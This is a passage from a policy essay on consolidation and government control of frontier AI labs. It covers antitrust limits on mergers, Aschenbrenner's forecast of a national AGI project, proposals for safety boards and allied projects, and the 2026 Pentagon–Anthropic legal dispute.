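In the OpenAI case, the British authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence but not control. Microsoft had invested billions, had informal access to OpenAI's governance, held an exclusive licence to its technology and had been its only supplier of compute. But the authority gave weight to signs that OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI had new investors, a bank credit line and a revised contract that let it buy compute elsewhere if Microsoft didn't match the offer. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to match such offers and disclosed that it would hold about 27% of OpenAI.

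Vaithyanathan interprets this history as continued dependence in a new form. That seems too pessimistic about OpenAI, which once had a single compute supplier and can now buy from several, making it harder for Microsoft to absorb. Anthropic has also spread its compute contracts across suppliers. The leading labs have used their success to reduce their dependence, while Inflection and Windsurf lost their leaders to larger companies.

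Vaithyanathan's argument about the law is stronger. Companies can structure a deal to get much of what a purchase would give them while staying below the threshold for review. Nvidia may have done this in its deal with the chip designer Groq, as IPWatchdog argues. Regulators have some room to respond. The UK treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as reviewable, and Brazil used a discretionary power to call in the same deal because it looked like a purchase in substance. But a test broad enough to cover every influential investment would also cover a great deal of ordinary investing, which Vaithyanathan accepts would be a real drawback.

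American authorities have mostly not intervened. According to Jing, an FTC study found that Microsoft's and Amazon's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic were in effect tied to the labs' promises to spend money on the investors' cloud services. By May 2026 the FTC had not brought a case over these partnerships or the team hires.

### Would American law let two leaders merge?

A merger between Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, would be a straightforward change of control between direct competitors, so none of these gaps would apply. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. To judge this, the FTC and the Justice Department's 2023 merger guidelines use an index that adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares, in percentage points. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800.

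Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic and OpenAI each had 30% of the market, Google had 20% and two others had 10% each. The index would be 30² + 30² + 20² + 10² + 10², or 2,400. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so a merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise it by 1,800 points, eighteen times the limit of 100. Even if a company with 30% bought a lab with 2%, the index would rise by 120. SpaceX's purchase of xAI would have added almost nothing, because SpaceX had no frontier lab of its own.

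The companies could contest the presumption by arguing that the relevant market is much wider, or that cheap Chinese models would keep prices down. A lab close to bankruptcy could argue that it would otherwise disappear, but courts accept this defence only if no other available buyer would harm competition less. The defence might save a merger between a leader and a struggling lab, but it is very unlikely to save one between two leaders.

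Antitrust enforcers might not stop a merger, even if the arithmetic counts against it. The FTC recently lost its attempt to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Ahuja thinks both the Trump administration and the courts have become too lenient. The government could also decline to sue, or even ask for the merger as part of a national programme. State attorneys general, private parties and foreign authorities could still object.

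A legal fight might also take too long. The FTC sued to stop Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up in February 2022, seventeen months after announcing the deal. If two labs agreed to merge in early 2027 and met similar resistance, they could still be separate companies by the time AI research no longer needed people.

Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's directors, whom a nonprofit foundation appoints, would also have to want the merger. Past approaches have failed. Reuters reported that when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it asked Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging the two companies, and Amodei declined. In February 2025 Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and the board refused.

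Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem to have held no merger talks with each other in 2026, or at least none that became public. The law, the founders and the limited time left are all obstacles, so a merger of two of these three before the endpoint looks unlikely, with perhaps a 5% chance unless a government pushes for it. It is much more likely that at least one of the companies trailing them will sell itself or drop out.

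### Merging for the sake of safety

Labs might also combine because they fear the effects of a race between them. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

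OpenAI still had the charter on its website after it restructured in October 2025. But the charter is a statement of policy, not a contract with OpenAI's rivals, so Anthropic couldn't sue to enforce it. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival had met the charter's conditions.

The timing condition may be the easiest to meet. If AIs overtake human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a leading lab could plausibly have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. On Erdil's slower forecast, the condition is many years from being met. Outperforming humans at AI research is also a narrower achievement than AGI as the charter defines it, so OpenAI could accept the faster forecast and still say that no lab was close enough to AGI.

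It is harder to see OpenAI conceding that the rival would get there first. When two labs are as close as OpenAI and Anthropic, each can believe it will win. OpenAI would also have to trust the rival's values and safety work. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but its founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its direction, and OpenAI's executives would find it awkward to announce that those founders had been right. Investors who paid for a share of a future leader would also object.

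Competition law would also get in the way. OpenAI could lawfully decide by itself to stop training frontier models, but an agreement with Anthropic that one of them would stop competing is close to what the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, was written to prevent. The antitrust agencies have withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, Krishnamurthy notes, so the two companies would have little official guidance on what help was allowed. They might need a promise from the government not to prosecute, which would bind only the government that gave it.

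If one lab pulled clearly ahead, the trailing lab's researchers would by then have less to teach it, and the trailing lab's most useful contribution would probably be its chips. SpaceX already rents a stronger rival chips that it struggled to use well itself, and it charges billions of dollars a month. If OpenAI were the lab that fell behind, its shareholders would presumably expect rent for its chips too.

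## The case for a government-run project

A government could remove most of the obstacles to a merger of the leading labs. It could promise not to enforce competition law, pay off the shareholders and leave the founders little choice but to agree. Some people expect the US government to go further and put officials in charge of the merged lab. They think superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would be too powerful a weapon to leave with a company.

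Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. This is mainly a forecast, though he also thinks such a project would be the least bad option.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument begins with military power. Aschenbrenner expects AI to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. Superintelligence could invent new weapons, break into well-defended computer systems and use stealthy drones to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. A lead of a few months might then decide a war, and governments would treat AI more like nuclear weapons than the internet.

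A leading company could lose its advantage if a rival stole its model weights. Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could protect its weights once Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. The company would have to vet its researchers strictly, monitor them constantly, move them into rooms built for classified work and defend its data centres against physical attack. It would need help with much of this from the government's intelligence agencies. He thinks security alone would make a government project necessary.

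Aschenbrenner also objects to leaving so much power with a chief executive. The head of the winning lab might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need employees' cooperation, because AIs would have replaced most of them. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas he writes that the labs' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which took Sam Altman back within days of dismissing him.

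Aschenbrenner's last premise concerns safety. Suppose tests of a new model look ambiguous and its developer wants three more months to study them, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Competing companies would find it hard to wait, and regulators would be too slow for a situation that changed every week. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would handle this well, but he thinks it would have a better chance than several start-ups.

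He thinks the government might hire the labs as it hires Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud companies. He doesn't expect it simply to confiscate the labs. They would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

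Not all of these premises lead to a single project. The risk of theft is a reason for the government to guard the labs, and the fear that a chief executive will become too powerful is a reason for it to control how a lab uses its models, but it could do both without merging the labs. The case for merging depends on two further claims: that America needs to pool its chips and researchers to stay ahead of China, and that a lab can realistically slow down only if its domestic rivals do too. Someone who rejects those claims could accept everything else and expect the government to direct several labs it does not own.

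### How his predictions stand

| Prediction | Date he gave | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Has happened |
| Officials seriously ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026–27 | Some use the comparison |
| The government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not started |
| AI agents widely automate programming and other office work | 2027–28 | Well advanced in programming, less so elsewhere |
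| AI research enters an "intelligence explosion" | 2028–29 | Faster progress, but no explosion yet |
| Superintelligence exists | 2030 | Open |

Aschenbrenner's technical predictions have been more accurate than his political ones. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, a year or more before Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion, but the government project meant to manage it has not begun. If both trends continue, the project will start too late. Aschenbrenner allowed for that possibility, since he regards the date as one of the main uncertainties and warns that a last-minute intervention would be far more chaotic than an early one.

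He would also say that two quiet years prove little. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than 10% of GDP. He expects the government to respond to AI just as suddenly, perhaps after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in a lab. This is a fair defence, but it makes his forecast hard to test before the end of 2028. If there is still no project by then, even though AI can do most AI research, his claim that one is inevitable will look wrong.

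The idea of a government-run project had official backing before 2026. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress has not acted on that recommendation. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

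### Can the labs keep secrets from China?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people about how a national project might work, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces soldiers and builders of data centres. They conclude in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab.

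Much of their evidence consists of insiders' accounts:

- A former OpenAI researcher described two security holes. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off its servers undetected. He said that managers knew about both and left them open for months.
- Lab insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. At one lab, researchers joked that they worked for "the leading Chinese AI lab".
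- Researchers at several labs said that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Locking up the weights would not stop that kind of leak.
- A former intelligence official said that unpublished Google research had reached university students in China.

Public cases support the general picture. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave them access to customers' data. Harris and Harris also point out that American agencies may not spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies face no such restriction. China's government could therefore know more about a lab's latest work than the US government does.

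There is good evidence that American labs have weak security, but not that China already has all their secrets. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, many passages contain redactions, and Harris and Harris recommend *assuming* that China knows every American lab's algorithmic secrets because they would be easy to steal. In October the best Chinese model was still well behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. If Chinese labs knew all the American methods, that gap should have narrowed, unless a chip shortage kept them from using what they stole. The interviews are also at least 20 months old, and Harris and Harris acknowledged even then that the labs had improved.

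Better security doesn't require a government takeover. Harris and Harris want the government to share intelligence about threats with the labs, and they want the National Security Agency to help secure the labs' systems, whether or not a national project begins.

### Who would own it and pay for it

If one department oversaw the project, Harris and Harris think it would have to be the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and looks after nuclear weapons. It has expertise in supercomputers, electricity, secrecy and preventing the spread of dangerous technology. But most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage day-to-day frontier research. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The AI labs would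 do the research in a public-private partnership.

Harris and Harris would split the cost of the project between private investors and taxpayers. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and a secure project would cost considerably more each year. Investors would keep paying for more capable AI and would receive the profits from any model the project judged safe to sell, perhaps in proportion to what each lab was worth when the labs merged. Taxpayers would fund security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to pay for.

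The project would also need new buildings. Harris and Harris report that several teams have studied whether an existing data centre could be made secure enough, and have reached the preliminary conclusion that it could not. Spies can sometimes read what a computer is doing from the electromagnetic signals it gives off, so a secure building would keep its servers well away from the walls. The building would stand in the middle of the country, far from towns, partly to limit deaths if an enemy attacked it.

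Harris and Harris recognise that Congress would probably provide unprecedented sums only once AI was obviously a weapon of mass destruction, which would be too late to build securely. They would have liked construction to start before there was much political support for it. By the end of 2026 the problem is worse, because a data centre takes years to plan and build, and AI could be doing its own research within one year.

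Under such a project, private shareholders would keep a financial claim and the labs' staff would keep their jobs, so it would count as a national project only if officials decided what to build. The term "general supervision" doesn't specify whether they would. Managers who understand the research better than their supervisors could end up making most of the important decisions.

### How the project could operate

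Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how officials could make a government-run project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project. Congress would have to grant that power. She suggests appointing the board like the one that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from the same party.

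A new model would have to pass at least four checkpoints. The technical team would go to the board before pretraining, before further training, before anyone inside the project used the model, and whenever the team wanted to give it extra data, computing power or access to other systems. Each time, the team would present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step was safe enough. The project would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

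Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run at once, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. They would then have about an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through a designated person on site, because the data centre would have no outside connection.

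Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who measure risk from the people who manage it, so that a wish to continue the project would not bias the estimates. For the same reason, the office that tracks China's progress would be independent of the teams building AI. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that overestimating Germany's progress had made them less cautious than they should have been. The office tracking China would also prepare plans for emergencies such as theft of the weights, a Chinese threat of war or an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. A separate team at a national laboratory would work on ways to verify an international agreement to slow down.

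Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the proposal has one large difficulty. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for AI much more capable than today's, so a project that obeyed these rules would probably have to pause. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China would face great pressure to overrule the board. The rules would help most if both countries were already willing to slow down. If they weren't, the board's legal power to say no would matter more than all the other safeguards combined.

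### Comparison with the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. In its peak year, the United States spent about 0.4% of GDP on it. The same share of today's economy would be roughly $120 billion, well under half of what the big cloud companies expected to spend in 2025. A government would need a much larger budget to outspend the private sector. Spending just one of Aschenbrenner's trillions in a single year would take more than 3% of GDP, about eight times the wartime peak. Congress found such sums during the Covid emergency, but it sent much of that money directly to voters and their employers.

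A government AI project would need far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, which employed around 130,000 at its height, most of them building and running the plants that made uranium and plutonium. The core team Aschenbrenner describes would have a few hundred researchers. The government could easily move that many people to the desert, but it would struggle to replace those who refused to go. Harris and Harris expect many researchers to accept the isolation and surveillance because they see the work as a calling.

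Vetting may be a harder problem. A senior researcher at one leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of the lab's researchers were born abroad, and that a good number are Chinese citizens. China's security service puts pressure on people through their relatives at home, so strict rules would exclude some excellent researchers who have done nothing wrong. The Manhattan Project also depended on immigrants, including Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard.

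The wartime project kept whole towns secret from the public and nearly all of Congress, but a superintelligence project's data centres would use too much electricity to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed, so the two expect China to know about the project from the start, speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American effort. A government project might therefore cause escalation, but they argue that a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke China too. The project's methods might still be kept secret, although the wartime project failed to do this when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

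The Manhattan Project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939, and Fermi then waited months for $6,000 in research funding. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941 and tested a bomb in July 1945. A project that began in earnest this month and took as long would finish in July 2030. Merging existing labs could be much faster because they have already done most of the work, but the merged project would rely on the buildings that Harris and Harris think nobody can secure.

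### Is AI more like the bomb or like electricity?

Governments never ran a Manhattan Project for most of the technologies that armies depend on. Electricity, steel, explosives and computing are all vital in war, and private firms still produce most of them. The state buys what it needs and keeps only the last few steps secret. Anyone can learn how a power station works, but they still couldn't build a stealth bomber without the plans. If AI is a general input like electricity, the armed forces can buy it from the labs and add their own secret data and tools without needing to own the industry.

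Aschenbrenner expects much of the industry to remain private. The government would take charge of AI development during the first dangerous years, and companies would then return to civilian uses. As precedents, he cites Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner, and the private companies that went on to run nuclear power stations.

The disagreement depends largely on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. In 2024 a model needed a lot of extra software to do anything complicated, which favoured the comparison with electricity. That comparison has become weaker since Aschenbrenner wrote, because today's agents need less help, and they will need still less if they can write the extra software themselves. Models are also easier to steal than power stations. A spy who copied a model's weights would have most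 of what the developer had paid for, provided he could find enough chips to run it.

The nuclear comparison also has problems, and Gibbons argues that it is misdirecting AI policy. A president who launches a nuclear weapon causes the harm directly, whereas a chief executive who releases a model makes it available to millions of people, and the harm comes later from some of them. Military command over the developer would do little to prevent misuse of a model that was already public. It could block the release, but that would also block the ordinary uses that make AI valuable.

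Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful as a warning about giving one person too much responsibility. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, who has the same fear about a chief executive. But in the United States the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that, and some members of Congress have tried to change it for first use. Copying the nuclear chain of command would therefore move control of superintelligence from one unaccountable person to one elected person. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than Aschenbrenner's talk of checks and balances suggests. He does say that Congress should know about the project this time and confirm its senior officials.

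### What the government has actually built

In November 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order that created the Genesis Mission, a national programme for using AI in science. He described the race for dominance in AI as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but set no budget, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gave priority to scientific fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, space, quantum computing and semiconductors.

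The programme has grown quickly. In July 2026 the administration promised it more than $5 billion from over 15 federal agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The aims include finding the causes of chronic disease, running the electricity grid more cheaply and speeding up the design of nuclear weapon components. The same day, the Department of Energy chose its first 278 research projects. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest will spend $60 million over three years using AI to build and run nuclear power plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

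By October the total had reached 297, and the name had changed. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the work as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The White House says on its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website that the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence", and promotes "SI literacy" for schoolchildren. Officials now use the phrase for AI in general, so an American "super intelligence" programme may not involve building the kind of system Aschenbrenner has in mind.

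The White House's list of challenges does not include building a general-purpose frontier model. Genesis researchers get computing time, scientific data and advanced AI models, and industry partners supply the models. The government is thus a customer of the private developers, as it would be if the leading company kept its lead. The sums are also small by the industry's standards. At the rate reported in November, Anthropic pays SpaceX more than $5 billion for computing power every two months.

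Genesis could still make a national project easier to start. It has given the Department of Energy, which Harris and Harris would prefer as the project's owner, a shared computing platform and working relationships with AI companies. But for now it counts slightly against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because an administration that compares AI to the Manhattan Project chose to buy access to other people's models when it could have set up its own lab.

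### A project shared by allies

Aschenbrenner would like America's allies to take part, in an alliance whose main purpose would be to help the United States win. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain would contribute DeepMind, while Japan and South Korea would contribute their chip suppliers and other democracies their industries. A wider group of countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

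Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a more detailed plan in which the allies would also restrain the United States. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project would aim first for AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and then for superintelligence.

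Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because Forethought hopes that China might join later. The shares would be divided as follows:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
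- Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10%, half of it split equally and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

With 52% of the shares, the United States could decide most questions alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its fundamental goals would take two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, unless the rules corrected for this. Only the need for five other founders' consent would then restrain it. If every share carried a vote, it would also need almost all the other founders' votes, or some from outside, to reach two-thirds.

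The project would hire one or more existing labs and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and every founder would have a switch that could shut them down. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so that nobody could use them without the cooperation of two-thirds of the founders. Like the keys in Bostrom's plan, the switches and divided weights would help to stop the United States from taking everything once the AI exists.

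Forethought tentatively prefers a project controlled by several countries, for two main reasons. Like Bostrom's single company, the project could pause at a dangerous moment, and shared control would make it harder for one country's leader to use AI to become a dictator. But Forethought worries that such an unusual organisation would make decisions slowly and badly, and that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less.

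A lot would have to happen before such a project could start. People in the United States would have to persuade their government to open talks. A few other democracies would need to form a bloc to bargain together, then offer Washington money, researchers and first claim on scarce chips. If that failed, they could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, close their markets or build a rival project. Washington would have to believe the threats, or at least want the benefits, and then accept limits on a technology in which it already leads.

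The allies' best chance of a shared project would come if American leaders believed that AI was about to improve itself very rapidly, though those leaders might then decide that they had no time for a treaty. Forethought thinks they are more likely to see AI as a very important but ordinary technology, like electricity. In that case the main attraction of a shared project would be splitting the cost, but American investors have so far been willing to pay without help from allies. A shared project therefore seems much less likely than an American one, with perhaps a 2% or 3% chance of existing before 2030.

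## The case that governments direct the labs without owning them

A government may be able to control frontier AI without running its own project. It can test the labs' models before release, decide which foreigners may use them, vet the researchers and perhaps buy some shares, while private investors keep paying for the chips. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two researchers in AI governance, call this soft nationalisation. In 2024 they predicted that the US government would tighten its control over the labs step by step and take full ownership only as a last resort. In 2026 the government began to intervene, though not in the order they expected.

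### Why Cheng and Katzke doubt a takeover

Cheng and Katzke agree with Aschenbrenner that AI will matter too much to military power for Washington to leave it alone, but they don't expect officials to merge the labs into one project. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when Cheng and Katzke wrote, and seizing only the AI teams would wreck the companies' long-term plans and lead to years of lawsuits. American officials also tend to believe that private competition put the country ahead. Above all, Cheng and Katzke think the government can get nearly everything it wants for national security without owning a lab.

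Their point about the cost of buying a lab has become stronger, because Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth roughly as much as a year of federal discretionary spending.

They list thirteen sets of policy levers, most of which range from mild to severe. The table gives examples from seven of them.

| Area | A mild step | A severe step |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Early access to new models | Officials permanently inside the lab |
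| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of top executives |
| Research | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| Customers | A list of major customers | A government agency as the only distributor |
| Compute | A register of chips | State ownership of the main data centres |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government assignment of researchers to projects |
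| Ownership | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company |

Cheng and Katzke expect a government to start with mild steps and add stronger ones as its fears grow, though they don't put the thirteen sets in a fixed order. In their first scenario, China and Saudi Arabia lure away researchers with enormous salaries, and the US government responds with travel restrictions and officials stationed in the labs. In the second, a Chinese advance in drone swarms leads to security clearances and government seats on the labs' boards. The government buys a company outright only in the third, after a biotech start-up finds an easy way to design bioweapons.

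The term "soft nationalisation" covers too much. Federal inspectors work permanently at American nuclear power plants, and nobody considers those plants nationalised. If it includes both a list of customers and a government-appointed chief executive, almost any future will seem to confirm the theory. Cheng and Katzke's claim that mild steps come first is easier to test.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

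Several of the severe steps would need legal authority. Officials would most likely try the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in the act's first title. One lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.

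The second power goes much further. The president can make a company accept a contract, and can allocate its goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let it be used.

The Biden administration used a different part of the Act to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, which makes it hard to argue that AI falls outside the Act altogether. Lawyers disagree about what the government could order a lab to do.

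The government might demand Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. Its lawyers would argue that the model was the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service, so the government was ordering a product it doesn't sell. Under the regulations, a company may normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, but the Commerce Department can override that. Rozenshtein thinks neither side would clearly win, though the Act's broad wording about conditions slightly favours the government.

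An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer resisted those uses would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and courts are suspicious when officials claim enormous powers under vague laws. Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are a form of speech, which the government may not compel. Courts have not settled that question.

The Act also requires the president to find that what he wants is scarce, essential to national defence and impossible to obtain otherwise without serious disruption to the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Claude is hard to call scarce when several rivals sell similar models. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would also require a declared emergency, but this would be a weak restraint because the president can declare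 a national emergency himself.

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) would move the date to 11 December, when the government's current stopgap funding also runs out. Congress has renewed the Act many times, so it will probably do so again.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept those terms and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if he didn't. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

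On 3 March Hegseth turned to a different kind of law and declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label meant for products that might endanger government systems. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Trump had also told all federal agencies to cut ties with the company. Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth's two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as essential to national defence and the other treats it as a danger.

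Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with a company it called a saboteur, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

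On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. The majority held that Anthropic could pose such a risk whatever its motives. Anthropic said it had no remote switch that could turn Claude off. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use the same version forever.

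Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage and deception, and that a supplier that openly enforces its contract commits neither. Under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The parties have not settled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018.

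So far the government has done Anthropic limited damage by refusing to buy from it. MeriTalk reported in the spring that Pentagon contractors could still use Claude for their other work, and in November investors valued the company very highly while the designation was still in force. The ruling could have more effect on any competitor that relies more on military sales and now knows what might happen if it refuses the government.

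### Testing, export controls and government shares

Export controls affected Anthropic's main business much more directly. In June the government placed them on two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which "effectively" took both off the market, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic presumably couldn't exclude every foreign user and still sell the models normally at home. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available. The government thus delayed a frontier release without a new law, a contract or shares in the company.

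Official policy on testing was much milder. In May the Commerce Department's testing centre made agreements with AI companies that let it examine models before and after release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft would have made testing compulsory and allowed 90 days for it.

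In August officials went over a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, told CGTN (2026) that the government needs the power to block dangerous releases.

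The events of June suggest that the government already has something close to that power, at least when it can cite a security problem. A company that has watched officials hold back a competitor's models has a strong reason to volunteer its own for testing, so the arrangement is less voluntary than it looks. Because the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell how much the companies have conceded.

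In June and July there were also talks about government shareholdings in AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly proposed a 5% stake. In late September OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At that valuation, 5% would be worth about $70 billion.

Such a stake would bring the government money but little control, because a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. The government also gained little control when it bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The talks don't appear to have produced a deal with any frontier lab. Basu mentions no government stake in his account of the agreement OpenAI signed in September, and none of Anthropic's five share classes is reserved for the government.

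### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising "four layers of controls and auditing". These include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

The accord contains no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", so the government has kept the option of stricter rules. For now, the accord leaves control of frontier AI with the companies' managers and boards.

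Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four members:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it.
- Andrew Ferguson is chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

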